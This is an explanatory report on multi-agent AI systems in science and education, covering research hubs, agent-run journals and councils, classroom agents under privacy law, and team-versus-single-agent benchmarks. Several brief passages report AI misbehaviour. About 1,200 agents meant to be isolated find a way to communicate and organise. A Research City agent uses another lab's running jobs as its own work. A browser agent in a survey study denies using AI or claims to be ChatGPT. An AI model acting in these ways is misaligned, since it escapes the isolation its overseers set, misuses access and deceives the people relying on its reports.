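The number of agents affects what a research group has to supervise. A group with one agent can inspect a single memory and set of permissions, but a group with several also needs to know which agents may contact which others and which tools each can use. These rules are usually fixed, since none of the ten systems changes an agent's permissions during a run. Adding agents can also make a good result harder to interpret, because the improvement may actually come from a longer search or a better starting point.

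Akhbari classified the systems from their published descriptions and calls the result a descriptive map, not a validated measurement. Some cases are debatable. For example, Akhbari counts EvoX as having two agents, although its description doesn't identify a private memory for either.

### Linking laboratories through a shared hub

A chemist may need a database at one institution, a supercomputer at another and a robot at a third. MCP can connect an agent to each, but it does not track an experiment that runs across all three. The Science Context Protocol (SCP), an open-source standard from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, extends MCP to track such experiments. *SCP* (Jiang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) treats instruments, datasets, models and agents as tools that software can find and call through one interface.

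SCP has three main components. The chemist or an agent makes requests through a client. A central hub keeps a register of tools and coordinates each experiment. Each participating laboratory or data centre runs a server that connects its equipment to the hub.

Suppose the chemist asks for a way to make a compound and measure its activity. The client logs in to the hub and shows only the tools that the chemist may use. The hub breaks the request into steps, drafts several plans, and ranks them by estimated time, cost and risk. Once someone has selected a plan, the hub turns it into a list of operations, with the tool and earlier results that each one needs. It then sends the operations to the servers in order and checks the results as they arrive. If a step fails, the hub can pause or stop the experiment. It can also undo earlier steps when that is safe, but it cannot recover a sample that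 the robot has already used.

In SCP, the hub authenticates users and checks what they may do in each experiment. Every request includes the user's credentials and an experiment number, so the hub can trace an action to a person or agent. Each server also enforces its own institution's access rules. A laboratory could therefore let outsiders read its measurements through the hub while reserving its robot for its own staff.

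Even with these permissions, a person might not be the one who chooses the experiment, because Jiang and colleagues let either a human researcher or a "higher-level AI scientist" select from the ranked plans. An institution that wants a person to approve each use of its robot would have to add that rule.

The hub also keeps a joint record of the plan and its execution, which the shop and its coffee supplier lacked when they communicated over A2A. However, every institution depends on the hub's operator. A fault or break-in at the hub could affect experiments at all of them, whereas a fault in one A2A agent at first affects only that agent's owner.

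Jiang and colleagues say their platform offers more than 1,600 tools. This is the builders' own count, and it doesn't show how many institutions use the tools together or how many experiments they have completed.

### The Bohrium and SciMaster federation

Zhang and colleagues describe a larger platform, which the Beijing company DP Technology develops with several Chinese universities and institutes. Its Bohrium layer offers literature searches, computing and laboratory equipment as services that agents can call. SciMaster, the orchestrator, combines these services into longer projects. Other developers can add their own tools and agents, and Zhang and colleagues write that federation depends on "shared contracts" rather than "shared ownership".

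These contracts are technical specifications that set out what a tool accepts and returns, the conditions under which it runs, and the record it must leave. They let one developer's agent use another's results, but they don't by themselves establish who pays if those results are wrong.

SciMaster's builders estimate that developers have created about a thousand scientific agents and applications around it. The estimate combines agents with other applications and does not show how many exchange work with an agent from a different owner. Zhang and colleagues describe eleven of the more mature workflows, some deployed and some still prototypes. They report that these workflows cut some work in numerical physics from months to days, which is also the builders' own measurement.

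Human scientists set the goals, the constraints and the criteria for judging results. SciMaster enforces limits in software, for example by capping an agent's share of computing time, because its designers do not assume that agents will always comply. In the laboratory, Bohrium can restrict an instrument to a safe range of settings and bring in a person for riskier operations.

This is federated governance with a central platform operator, much like an online marketplace. The agents may have many owners, but the operator runs the registry, the accounts and the records of the agents' work. It already charges for some services based on use. Zhang and colleagues are still exploring how to reward the people who contribute tools and agents.

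### Venues open to outside agents

Agents can already act as authors and reviewers. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, cites the Agents4Science conference and the aiXiv platform as examples, but doubts that rules made for human scientists will suit agents. Unlike a person, who needs time to write a paper and has a reputation to protect, an agent can write many papers quickly, and its owner can replace it with a copy under a new name. Reviewing agents may also share a model with the author and miss the same mistakes.

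ClawdLab restricts what each participant can do. Its developers drew on lessons from Moltbook, a social network for agents. In the design described by Asaria and colleagues, a principal investigator leads each lab, a critic has a separate role, and a quorum reviews the work. A task must face criticism before the lab commits resources to it. The developers also plan a shared commons that would reward agents with computing time once their work had passed quality checks.

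When the leader and the critic are separate agents, it is harder for an agent to approve its own project. The separation would help less if one owner controlled both, or if both ran on the same model and missed the same error.

Törnberg's MoltJournal is a scientific journal that agents use through a programming interface. Its rules form a machine-readable "constitution" with a version number, so that authors can tell which rules applied at the time. A public log records activities and decisions. The journal holds the agent's operator responsible for a submission and records which model contributed to it. An operator who replaces a discredited agent with a fresh copy therefore keeps the same record, if the journal can recognise the operator.

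MoltJournal's reviewers judge separately whether the evidence supports a claim and whether the claim is important. Human journals often combine these judgments because they have limited space, which makes replications and negative results hard to publish. A journal for agents has less need to save space, so it could accept any sound finding and then help readers find the important ones.

### Directing a population by rules

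In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate found a way to communicate and began to organise themselves. Törnberg and Asaria et al. both conclude from this incident that designers should give agents an organisational structure before they improvise one. Törnberg draws seven principles from research on how people manage shared resources and produce reliable knowledge.

| Principle | How it could work in science | What could defeat it |
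|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contribution | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others' work | Superficial reviews, or operators who trade favourable ones |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their powers by performing well, and authors can appeal | Established editors who accumulate power |
| Separate functions | Reviewers assess soundness apart from importance | Poor coordination between the two assessments |
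| Independent perspectives | Reviewers come from different operators and write their assessments before seeing anyone else's | Models that share the same errors |
| Criticism and correction | Replication earns rewards, and the record shows whether a claim still stands | Too many weak or tactical challenges |
| Human direction | Human-governed bodies set goals and acceptable risks, while agents choose methods | Agents that pursue a measurable goal and neglect unexpected discoveries |
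| Adaptation | Researchers compare different rules and revise them | Informal habits that bypass the formal rules |

Under these principles, people control the purpose of the research and leave much of the method to agents. Operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them on submissions. Agents could also earn rewards for progress towards a public goal once others had independently validated that progress.

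MoltJournal puts into practice the first five principles, which govern how a journal evaluates papers. The sixth covers what agents should research. Törnberg, who operates the journal and declares this as a competing interest, reports no results from it. He proposes experiments in which similar groups of agents do the same work under different rules. For example, one group might have to review papers before submitting any, while another could review voluntarily. Researchers could then compare the quality of the work and whether the agents kept to their assigned purpose.

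### Directing a population by budget

Asaria and colleagues have built Research City, a system that resembles a research council. It contains a few hundred "principal investigators", persistent agents with their own identities and memories. Some favour risky ideas, others extend work that already looks promising, and "skeptics" try to replicate or refute results. The agents belong to labs that compete for a single pool of computing time, measured in dollars.

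A human "mayor" starts each round with a call for proposals that states a topic, a budget and a time limit. Every principal investigator in the invited labs either submits a proposal or declines and explains why the work isn't worth doing. Three AI judges then score each proposal separately. One considers whether the method supports the claim, the second whether the work justifies its cost, and the third whether it is worth the risk. The best proposals receive grants, and each successful investigator directs a group of about a hundred agents.

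The mayor, a person, has considerable influence over what the agents study but doesn't assign tasks. The mayor writes the calls, chooses which labs receive them, sets the judges' instructions and decides how much computing time is available. In the first series of calls, the mayor asked only for improvements to the initial training of language models. The labs themselves proposed studying "growth", in which a large model starts from a smaller trained one instead of from scratch. The mayor wrote later calls in response to the labs' papers, and so decided which of the agents' specific questions to pursue further.

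One lab reported that growth could reach the same quality with about 30% less computing. It had rebuilt the whole training process and counted the computing used to train the small model, which made the comparison fairer. Other labs tested the claim and did not all agree, so the mayor opened another call to settle it. The papers have had no external review.

Asaria and colleagues count about 10,000 researchers in the city, including every agent that has ever done research there. The labs had submitted about 150 proposals in the completed rounds, and a few dozen had become projects. This shows that the procedure can run at scale, but not that it produces better science, because the team has yet to compare it with a central planner or an unorganised group using the same computing budget.

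A lab receives its grant before it knows the result, so a negative finding does not reduce its funding. Reputation is harder to assign fairly because it depends on project success, and an early success can attract later grants regardless of merit. If the judges can see reputations, the design adds a lottery among proposals close to the funding line.

The first rounds revealed several weaknesses. One small call attracted almost a hundred proposals, because agents can write them easily. The judge of boldness gave scores about 12 points lower than the other judges on a 100-point scale, and Asaria and colleagues cannot yet tell whether the proposals were timid or the judge was too harsh. A more serious problem arose because the labs shared computers, although the city gave each lab a separate identity. An agent looked through the running jobs, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier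 work, and cited the results.

Asaria and colleagues regard the size of the computing pool as the natural point of human control. Agents that improve their own institutions could rewrite the calls, the invitations and the judges' instructions, because these are text, but they could not enlarge the pool. This control works only if the agents cannot get computing time elsewhere.

### Directing a population by market

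*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes letting agents buy and sell data, ideas and access to laboratories. The researchers expect new hypotheses to cost almost nothing, while testing remains slow and expensive. A clinical trial needs volunteers, and a test of a drought-resistant crop must wait for the growing season. A market would help decide which hypotheses deserve the limited resources for testing.

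An idea would pass through four stages:

1. The agent records a digital fingerprint of its idea and experimental plan, which establishes that it had the idea by that date.
2. Other agents stake computing credits on whether the idea is sound and practical, and their bets help set its price.
3. A laboratory with the right equipment buys a licence to test the idea.
4. If the test succeeds, software automatically pays a royalty to the originator.

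This arrangement lets one organisation specialise in ideas and another in experiments. It may suit a standard chemical test better than exploratory research, in which scientists often revise an idea while testing it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that real research involves more of this back-and-forth.

The market would also include negative results, which scientists rarely publish. But a company that advertises that a molecule doesn't work as a catalyst has already given away the valuable information. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest a registry that stores only the fingerprints of past experiments. An agent could find out that someone has already run its planned experiment, then pay to see the result. This would work only if laboratories described their experiments in the same way, which they seldom do now.

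Several parties would share control. Prices would influence which ideas get tested, institutions would verify who owns each agent, and regulators would keep certain dangerous data off the open market. Public bodies would also need to intervene, because buyers tend to favour profitable applications over basic research and diseases of rich countries over those of poor ones. Governments could reserve computing time for basic science, and charities could promise to pay for treatments of neglected diseases.

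To assign credit, the system would record each time an agent used an earlier result. People whose work made a discovery possible could then receive payment if it proved valuable years later. The records would show that an agent had used a result but not how much the result mattered, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that no objective measure of long-term impact exists.

A dishonest owner could create thousands of agents to make an idea look popular, or register meaningless failures to collect fees. The proposed defence is to make participants risk a deposit, but this favours wealthy institutions. Laboratories could also report tests that never took place. Instruments that digitally sign their readings would make this harder, although a signed reading from a contaminated sample would still be wrong.

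The market is so far only a proposal. There is evidence for one component. Human prediction markets have had some success in forecasting which experiments other scientists can reproduce, and recent studies suggest that groups of AI agents can make similar forecasts. But unlike some participants in the proposed market, these forecasters didn't own the ideas they were judging or earn royalties from them.

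The three proposals would handle a false result differently. Under Törnberg's principles, a reviewer from another operator might catch it before publication, and the journal could later change the claim's standing. In Research City, a skeptic would first have to win a grant to repeat the experiment. The market would hold back part of the author's earnings until an independent laboratory had reproduced the finding, without telling the laboratory whose work it was checking. This gives the laboratory a direct financial reason to check, but each replication would use laboratory capacity that the market is supposed to conserve.

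## Which agents communicate in education, and who may limit them?

A research group that lets its agents exchange results mainly risks its own time and money, but agents in a school may exchange information about a child who chose neither the software nor its supplier. Readers can easily overestimate how often this happens, because research on "multi-agent" education covers three kinds of system. Some simulate a classroom without any real pupils. Others prepare material for a teacher, who can check it before anyone uses it. A few have real students interact with several agents, and the best documented of these all come from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

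### Classrooms without pupils

*AgentSchool* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator as a "wind tunnel" for education, where researchers can look for problems in a teaching method before trying it in a real school. A bad method can do children lasting harm. Each simulated pupil has a stored record of its knowledge, its level of mastery and its misconceptions, and the lesson changes this record. In older simulators, a language model received only a description of a pupil and played the part.

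Ye and colleagues tested the simulator on a middle-school geography lesson, using five language models. They compared their new pupil agents with the older kind and gave each kind three teachers: an agent that adapts to the pupil, an older teacher agent, and a fixed script. Software estimated from the dialogue how well the pupils had mastered the material. The new pupil agents scored higher in all 15 comparisons, with averages of 0.20 to 0.37 against 0.11 to 0.20. The evidence for the adaptive teacher was weaker. With the new pupils, it produced the highest scores on only two of the five models, and the fixed script did best on two others.

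The older pupil agents had two misconceptions in every condition, while the new ones had from none to 44. Ye and colleagues value the variety because real pupils misunderstand a lesson in different ways. But they have not calibrated the simulator against data from real classrooms, so 44 misconceptions could be realistic or noise. They have not calibrated the simulated recess either, in which two aggressive agents drifted away from a group of 11 and the others grew closer. This resembles what teachers see in playgrounds, but the language models may be reproducing descriptions of playgrounds from their training data.

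In *A Simulation-Based Method for Testing Collaborative Learning Scaffolds Using LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Zhang and Lu (2026) had one teacher agent and five student agents discuss ten classical Chinese poems. When the student agents had to think before speaking, they repeated themselves less and challenged one another more. The paper claims "ecological validity", meaning that its results carry over to real settings. However, the simulation assumed that every student strictly followed the instruction to think first. No teenagers took part, and a teacher can't assume that they would follow it as strictly.

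### Material that a teacher can check

*FACET* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of three agents that produces mathematics worksheets for pupils of different abilities. A learner agent attempts a problem in the role of a pupil, for example one with little knowledge and high motivation. A teacher agent reads the attempt and writes a worksheet with suitable tasks and hints. An evaluator agent then scores the worksheet.

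The researchers tested four learner profiles on material from the German grade 8 curriculum. The evaluator scored ten runs for each profile, and five working teachers rated one worksheet of each type on the same scale from 1 to 6. The evaluator gave higher scores than the teachers. Its averages for clarity were 5.9 or 6, while theirs ran from 4.3 to 4.9. For pupils with little knowledge and low motivation, the teachers asked for clearer guidance and worked examples. A teacher relying on the automatic score would have had little reason to look for these faults.

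No pupil used the worksheets, so the study doesn't show whether they help anyone learn. It also used no pupils' data, because the learners were invented. But Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues want teachers to be able to create a learner agent for each student in a class, with details such as dyslexia or attention difficulties. The agents would then exchange sensitive information about real children, even though only the teacher would use the software.

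Other tools for teachers already work with such data. The agents in *MAVE* (2026) give teachers feedback based on videos of online classes, each showing about 18 students. The videos are public, but the students are identifiable, so the researchers replace their identities with anonymous labels in the material they release.

A teacher's approval protects students from bad material if the teacher has time to read it. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes a university course in which one agent writes the weekly material, another criticises it, and an instructor reviews everything before students see it. The second agent saves the instructor work, but the instructor is still responsible for catching errors, such as a flawed proof, that students would otherwise learn as correct.

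### Agents that teach real students

In SimClass, one student takes an online class with agents playing a teacher, a teaching assistant and up to four classmates, including a "class clown" and a "note taker". *Simulating Classroom Education with LLM-Empowered Agents* (Zhang, Zhang-Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a manager agent that reads the conversation and decides who speaks next. After each turn, it waits briefly and chooses again when the student speaks or the time runs out. The agents therefore communicate mostly through the class discussion, which the student can read. The student can choose which roles attend but cannot see the manager.

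Zhang and colleagues recruited over 400 university students for two courses, one on artificial intelligence and one on study skills, and 118 finished all the chapters. In the first course they averaged 68% in the quizzes and 65% in a final exam that drew on the same questions. No comparison group took these tests after being taught another way, so we can't tell from the scores whether the agents taught well.

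A smaller experiment with 48 other students comes closer to testing whether additional agents help. When the researchers removed the classmates from one version, students wrote less, with the average contribution falling from 18.9 to 13.9 words in the course on artificial intelligence and from 15.5 to 8.2 in the course on study skills. Students also rated the full version as more sociable and more helpful to their thinking. The researchers used their test only to exclude students who had not paid attention, so the experiment does not show whether longer messages were a sign of better learning.

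SimClass is closely related to MAIC ("Massive AI-empowered Course"), Tsinghua's platform for teaching with agents. *From MOOC to MAIC* (2024) reports on more than 500 students who took the same two courses over three months. The quiz averages match those from SimClass, so the two papers probably describe many of the same students and should not count as independent trials. Students rated the AI instructor 4.12 out of 5 for explaining the course's goals, but only 3.51 for helping them understand their own strengths and weaknesses.

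Students tended to prefer a "continuous mode", in which the agents run the class among themselves while the student listens. One student said the AI had not reacted when they spoke, so they stopped trying. Students who sent more messages got better results, but keen students may write more and score higher whatever the software does. After the researchers adjusted for scores in the first module, the number of messages no longer reliably predicted the final exam result, but message length still did.

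In *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial on MAIC with 140 undergraduates and analysed data from 125. One group had a human lecturer, the second watched recorded lectures with a separate chatbot, and the third had an AI lecturer that they could interrupt. All three used the same slides and script, and the AI spoke in a copy of the lecturer's voice. On a test immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 12.8 percentage points higher than the group with the human lecturer.

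The cause of the difference is less clear. In the paper's text, the AI group is 11.2 points ahead of the group with recordings, but in its results table, 11.2 points is the recordings group's lead over the group with the human lecturer. If the table is right, students did almost as well with recordings as with the AI teacher, and the benefit may come mostly from studying at their own pace. Either way, the students dealt with a single AI teacher, so the trial doesn't test communication between agents.

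The evidence is stronger for AI that works without other agents. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested one AI tutor with 165 students in British secondary schools and found it at least as effective as human tutors, though human tutors supervised everything it did. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which covered 7,200 students, instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and their students did better in supervised exams.

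No trial has yet randomly assigned real learners to one agent or to several communicating agents, with the same material, and compared what they learned. There is even less evidence for schoolchildren, since the Tsinghua studies involved university students. People already use OpenMAIC, the newer version of the platform. *CogEvol* (Tu, Zhang-Li and colleagues, 2026) shows lessons in chemistry, geography and writing that the platform generated for live users, but such examples can't show how much those users learned.

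### A missed week passes through three agents

The systems above mostly keep information within one lesson. *Agentic AI for Education* (Arya Mary K J, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking agents across a whole institution. A student agent would follow each learner and recommend work. An educator agent would grade assignments, track attendance and flag struggling students. An institution agent would look for trends and predict who might drop out. When one agent detects an important event, such as a fall in a student's performance, it alerts the others.

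The researchers report that the system's grades matched the reference grades 94.1% of the time. They also report an F1 score of 89.5% for its dropout predictions, a measure that falls when the system misses students at risk or wrongly flags others. Their account of the results doesn't identify the students or the data behind these figures, so a school cannot tell whether to expect the same. Sudarshan, Sisodia and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Ecosystems in Higher Education*, propose a similar arrangement for universities and emphasise its value for students with special educational needs. They also describe a design rather than a working system.

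Suppose a school adopts such a design, and Leila, who is 15, hands in no mathematics for a week because her father is in hospital. The student agent needs the list of missing assignments to rearrange her work, but not the reason they are missing. Leila can keep the reason to herself, but if she tells the agent, her explanation may become part of the system's data. The supplier could prevent this by storing conversations separately from the records that trigger alerts. Her parents could ask the school not to give her a student agent, if the school treats it as optional.

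Next, the student agent alerts the educator agent. Leila's teacher has a good reason to know about the missing work, and would find out from the mark book anyway, but doesn't need a transcript of what Leila typed. The school could have the student agent first ask Leila whether she wants to explain the missing work herself, and send the alert only after a day or two. This would give her some control without letting her hide the problem indefinitely.

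The institution agent has the weakest claim to the information. It needs only the number of pupils who have fallen behind to plan extra lessons, but it needs Leila's name to warn a counsellor that she might drop out. Arya Mary K J and colleagues give both jobs to one agent, but a school could separate them and require her teacher to approve any alert that names her. The teacher, who may know about the hospital, could then stop a temporary family problem from becoming a risk score. The school could also set a date for deleting the alert, so that it doesn't affect how next year's teachers see her.

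To stop the transfer, the school has to limit what each agent can read as well as the messages it can send. In the published design, all three agents draw on data from the learning platform, assessments and attendance records. The institution agent could therefore find the missing week even if the teacher had dismissed the alert, just as the shop's agents affected each other through a calendar. The researchers' published algorithm has no step at which a pupil, parent or teacher approves what an agent reads or sends.

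The closest counterpart with real learners is a system on MAIC that predicts dropout and intervenes, described in *Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models* (2025). MAIC runs its own courses, so it can do this without passing the information to a separate school. Researchers have also started to ask who should control the agents. The developers of *ClassAid* (2026), a system that a graduate course used for programming exercises, asked in interviews whether instructors, students or both should be able to adjust an agent's behaviour. If the student is 15, the answer also has to include parents.

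### What the law lets each of them stop

The law usually gives the main decision to the school. Parents and pupils can see and challenge records, but they can seldom veto individual transfers.

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act generally requires a parent's written consent before a school discloses a pupil's records. This right passes to the student at 18 or on entering college. But the school can share records without consent with officials who have a legitimate educational interest. A supplier can count as an official if it does work that school staff would otherwise do and the school directly controls how it uses the records. Leila's parents could therefore inspect her record and ask for a correction, but they probably couldn't stop three agents from sharing it within the school's own system. The supplier could not use the record for its own purposes.

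The federal rule on children's online privacy gives parents more control when their child is under 13, so Leila is too old for its protection. Its latest revision requires online services to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the revision. Under the Federal Trade Commission's guidance, a school can consent for parents when the data serves only an educational purpose.

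In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires the school to have a specific purpose for each use of Leila's data and to use only the data needed for that purpose. This supports giving the institution agent a count instead of her name. A state school's legal basis for using the data is usually its public task rather than consent. In that case, Leila or her parents can object, and the school must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A supplier that processes the data for the school may do so only on the school's instructions.

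The EU's AI Act classes AI in education as high-risk if it decides on admission, evaluates learning outcomes, assesses what level of education someone should receive, or watches for cheating in tests. An educator agent that grades work would normally fall into this class, while a dropout warning is a less clear case. The duties for high-risk systems, which include human oversight and record-keeping, have not yet taken effect. A ban on inferring emotions in schools has applied since 2 February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices. Sudarshan and colleagues envisage learning agents that would adapt to a student's emotional state. Under the Commission's interpretation, an agent in an EU school could not do this by analysing Leila's face, but the ban would not cover an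 analysis of what she types.

England has kept most of the EU's data protection rules in its own law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on automated decisions, but people can still contest significant ones and ask for a person to review them. Since August 2024, schools in England have had to share daily attendance data with the Department for Education, so if Leila had missed school as well as homework, neither she nor her parents could have kept that from the government. The department also publishes safety standards for generative AI products in schools, which it first issued in January 2025 and revised a year later. Under these standards, suppliers should filter harmful content, log activity and protect personal data. Schools can use the standards when deciding what to buy.

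### A student's own agent on the school's platform

These rules assume that the school chose the agents. A student can bring one by opening the learning platform in a browser with a built-in agent and logging in as usual. The platform might then record only a visit by the student, as in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains how such agents operate a page. Some use an image of the page to choose where to click. Others read the page's code and its accessibility tree, a structured description of buttons, links and text that screen readers also use. The agent's software numbers each element, the language model picks a number, and the software clicks that element. A platform that scrambled this description to confuse agents would also make its pages harder for blind students to use.

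Researchers already use learning platforms to test web agents. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) built its tasks from the student guide to Canvas, a widely used platform, but ran them on a private copy with invented students and courses. The results therefore give schools little evidence of how many real students use agents for their coursework.

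Instructure, the company behind Canvas, told *The Verge* in late 2025 that it could not completely block AI agents because it does not control software on students' own devices. Also in 2025, the Modern Language Association, which represents American teachers of languages and literature, called for educators to have more control over these tools in their courses. In October of that year, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied to a video that showed the company's Comet browser completing an online course. He told people not to do this, but his appeal relies on students to restrain themselves, and the browser can still do the work.

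Learning platforms may be able to detect some agents. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three browser agents in February 2026 on online surveys, which face a similar problem. Perplexity's agent completed the basic survey in all ten attempts, but the page registered its text entry as pasting. Claude's agent correctly identified itself 33 times, claimed to be ChatGPT once, and denied using AI once. A learning platform could look for similar signs, but developers can change how their agents enter text, and students also paste their own work, so a paste event does not prove cheating.

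The same clicks can also be legitimate. A student who can't use a mouse might ask an agent to open the next page, and one with dyslexia might ask it to read out and simplify the instructions. Blocking all agents would take this help away and might breach the school's legal duties towards disabled students. Permitting every agent would let a student complete a course without reading it. A school could approve a particular agent for a particular student and task, such as navigating a quiz but not answering it. To enforce this in software, the platform would need to recognise the agent, and the agent's developer would need to make it respect the limit.

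Teachers can avoid part of the problem by testing students under supervision. The trial at 19 universities measured learning in supervised exams, and the course with AI-written material replaced its lectures with weekly closed-book tests. A browser agent can't take either kind of test. But supervised tests take up staff time, work poorly in some subjects, and don't correct the platform's records. If Leila's browser agent hands in her missing week of mathematics work, the school's student agent finds no gap to report, and her teacher has no reason to ask what happened.

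## Do agents achieve more by communicating?

Researchers have compared single agents with teams of agents on financial analysis, programming and customer service. Teams did much better on some tasks and much worse on others. Part of their advantage disappears when the single agent is allowed to use as much computing power as the team. Nobody has yet tested whether several teaching agents help real students learn more than one does.

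### Possible gains and their costs

Suppose the shop wants to choose a new coffee supplier from a list of 30. Three agents reading the catalogues in parallel would finish sooner than one agent reading them all. The agents could also specialise, with one comparing prices and another checking food safety certificates. A further agent could check the recommendation before the manager sees it, which is useful if it notices mistakes the others missed.

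The shop can get all of these benefits from agents it owns, and a more capable single agent might make the team unnecessary. But a supplier's agent can provide information that the shop's own agents could not work out, however much computing they used. The supplier will not hand over its stock database, but its agent can tell the shop whether 40 bags could arrive by Tuesday.

Every message uses computing resources, which developers usually measure in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, counts each message twice because one agent has to write it and another has to read it. If ten workers each send an orchestrator a report of 500 tokens, the exchange uses about 10,000 tokens.

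Messages also lose context. If the agent that reads the catalogues reports "delivers weekly" and leaves out "except in August", the agent that compares the suppliers cannot take the exception into account. Agents may also repeat each other's work if they have no information about what the others are doing.

These problems can grow faster than the team, because *n* agents can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 100 can form 4,950. An orchestrator avoids most of these connections, since 100 workers need only 100 links to it. But everything the workers find then has to fit into the orchestrator's context.

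### One agent against four kinds of team

The most extensive controlled comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, giving single agents and teams the same instructions and tools. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, task and design. Teams normally had three workers, organised in one of four ways:

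- independent, where the agents work separately and the system joins their answers together without comparing them
- centralised, where an orchestrator assigns the work, then checks and combines the results
- decentralised, where the agents debate for several rounds to reach agreement
- hybrid, where an orchestrator directs the workers but they can also message one another

The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

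| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | about 55 (independent) |
| Research across many web pages | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | about 21 (independent) |
| Office work, such as email and calendars | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | about 56 (independent) |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
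| Computer administration by typed commands | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (centralised) |
| Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |

The financial tasks are easy to divide. One worker can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. A single agent had to research these topics one at a time and tended to make little progress on any of them.

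In *Minecraft*, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents. It spent its effort on messages about a three-step job, although the recipe took one search and every agent could already see the inventory.

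Averaged over all the tasks, teams that communicated did about as well as a single agent. The single agent solved 46.6%, compared with 47.7% for decentralised teams, 46.3% for centralised ones and 45.2% for hybrids. Independent teams solved only 37.0%, but this is weak evidence about voting because the system never checked which answer most of the agents had given.

Kim and colleagues say that they matched the computing budgets, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but other figures in the paper suggest that the match was loose. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could take 45 between them. The single agent and the centralised team solved almost the same share of tasks, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per token, so the team must have used far more tokens. Some of the gain in financial analysis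 may therefore come from extra computing, which is less likely to explain the losses in *Minecraft*.

Larger teams were not consistently better. In a test with up to nine agents, one of Google's weaker models did best with seven, while debating teams built on a stronger Google model peaked at a smaller size. Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to the number of turns teams took. Doubling a team from five agents to ten roughly triples the turns on this curve.

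### How errors spread in a team

According to Kim and colleagues, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. They estimated amplification from records of the agents' work, as the extra work that errors caused during a task. Independent teams ultimately failed at 63.0% of tasks, only about 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for single agents. Amplification did not reliably predict a team's performance once the analysis accounted for the team's other characteristics.

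Orchestrators did help agents use facts they had already established. Single agents failed to do so in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and centralised teams in 8.3%. The extra messages in hybrid teams gave agents more chances to misunderstand one another or take on conflicting work. These coordination failures occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams and 1.8% in centralised ones.

### Is there a point at which teams stop helping?

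Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that adding agents helps when a single agent solves less than about 45% of the tasks and hurts when it solves more. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of a model and a type of task, either software repair or computer administration.

The evidence for the threshold is weaker than this record suggests. Each of those combinations had only 20 tasks, so the typical uncertainty is 20 percentage points either way. The effect behind the threshold is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for similarities between results on the same set of tasks. With this correction, the analysis still finds that teams do better on tasks where single agents already do well, but that doesn't show where teams stop being worthwhile.

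Chance can also create an apparent threshold. If a single agent has an unlucky run, its measured score is too low and the team's gain looks too large, and a lucky run does the opposite. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, prove that this alone makes gains appear to shrink as the single agent improves. They avoid the problem by measuring a model's ability and the team's gain on different tasks.

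Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on the web research tasks. The best team raised the score of GPT-5.2 from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%, so teams still helped some newer models. The formula had predicted that the hybrid design would work best for all three models, but that design was not the best for any of them.

### Anthropic's research system

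The largest published gain from a working product was reported by its own developer. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research, starts several subagents that search in parallel, and combines what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

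In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The multi-agent system therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, and the published comparison between the two does not control for this difference. Anthropic writes that such systems work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On another test of web research, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance.

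Early versions also divided work badly at times. Some started 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent told its subagents only to research "the semiconductor shortage", one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both looked into 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, suggested sources and clear boundaries. The company considers the design a poor fit for most programming and for work in which every agent needs the same context.

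### More agents or more computing?

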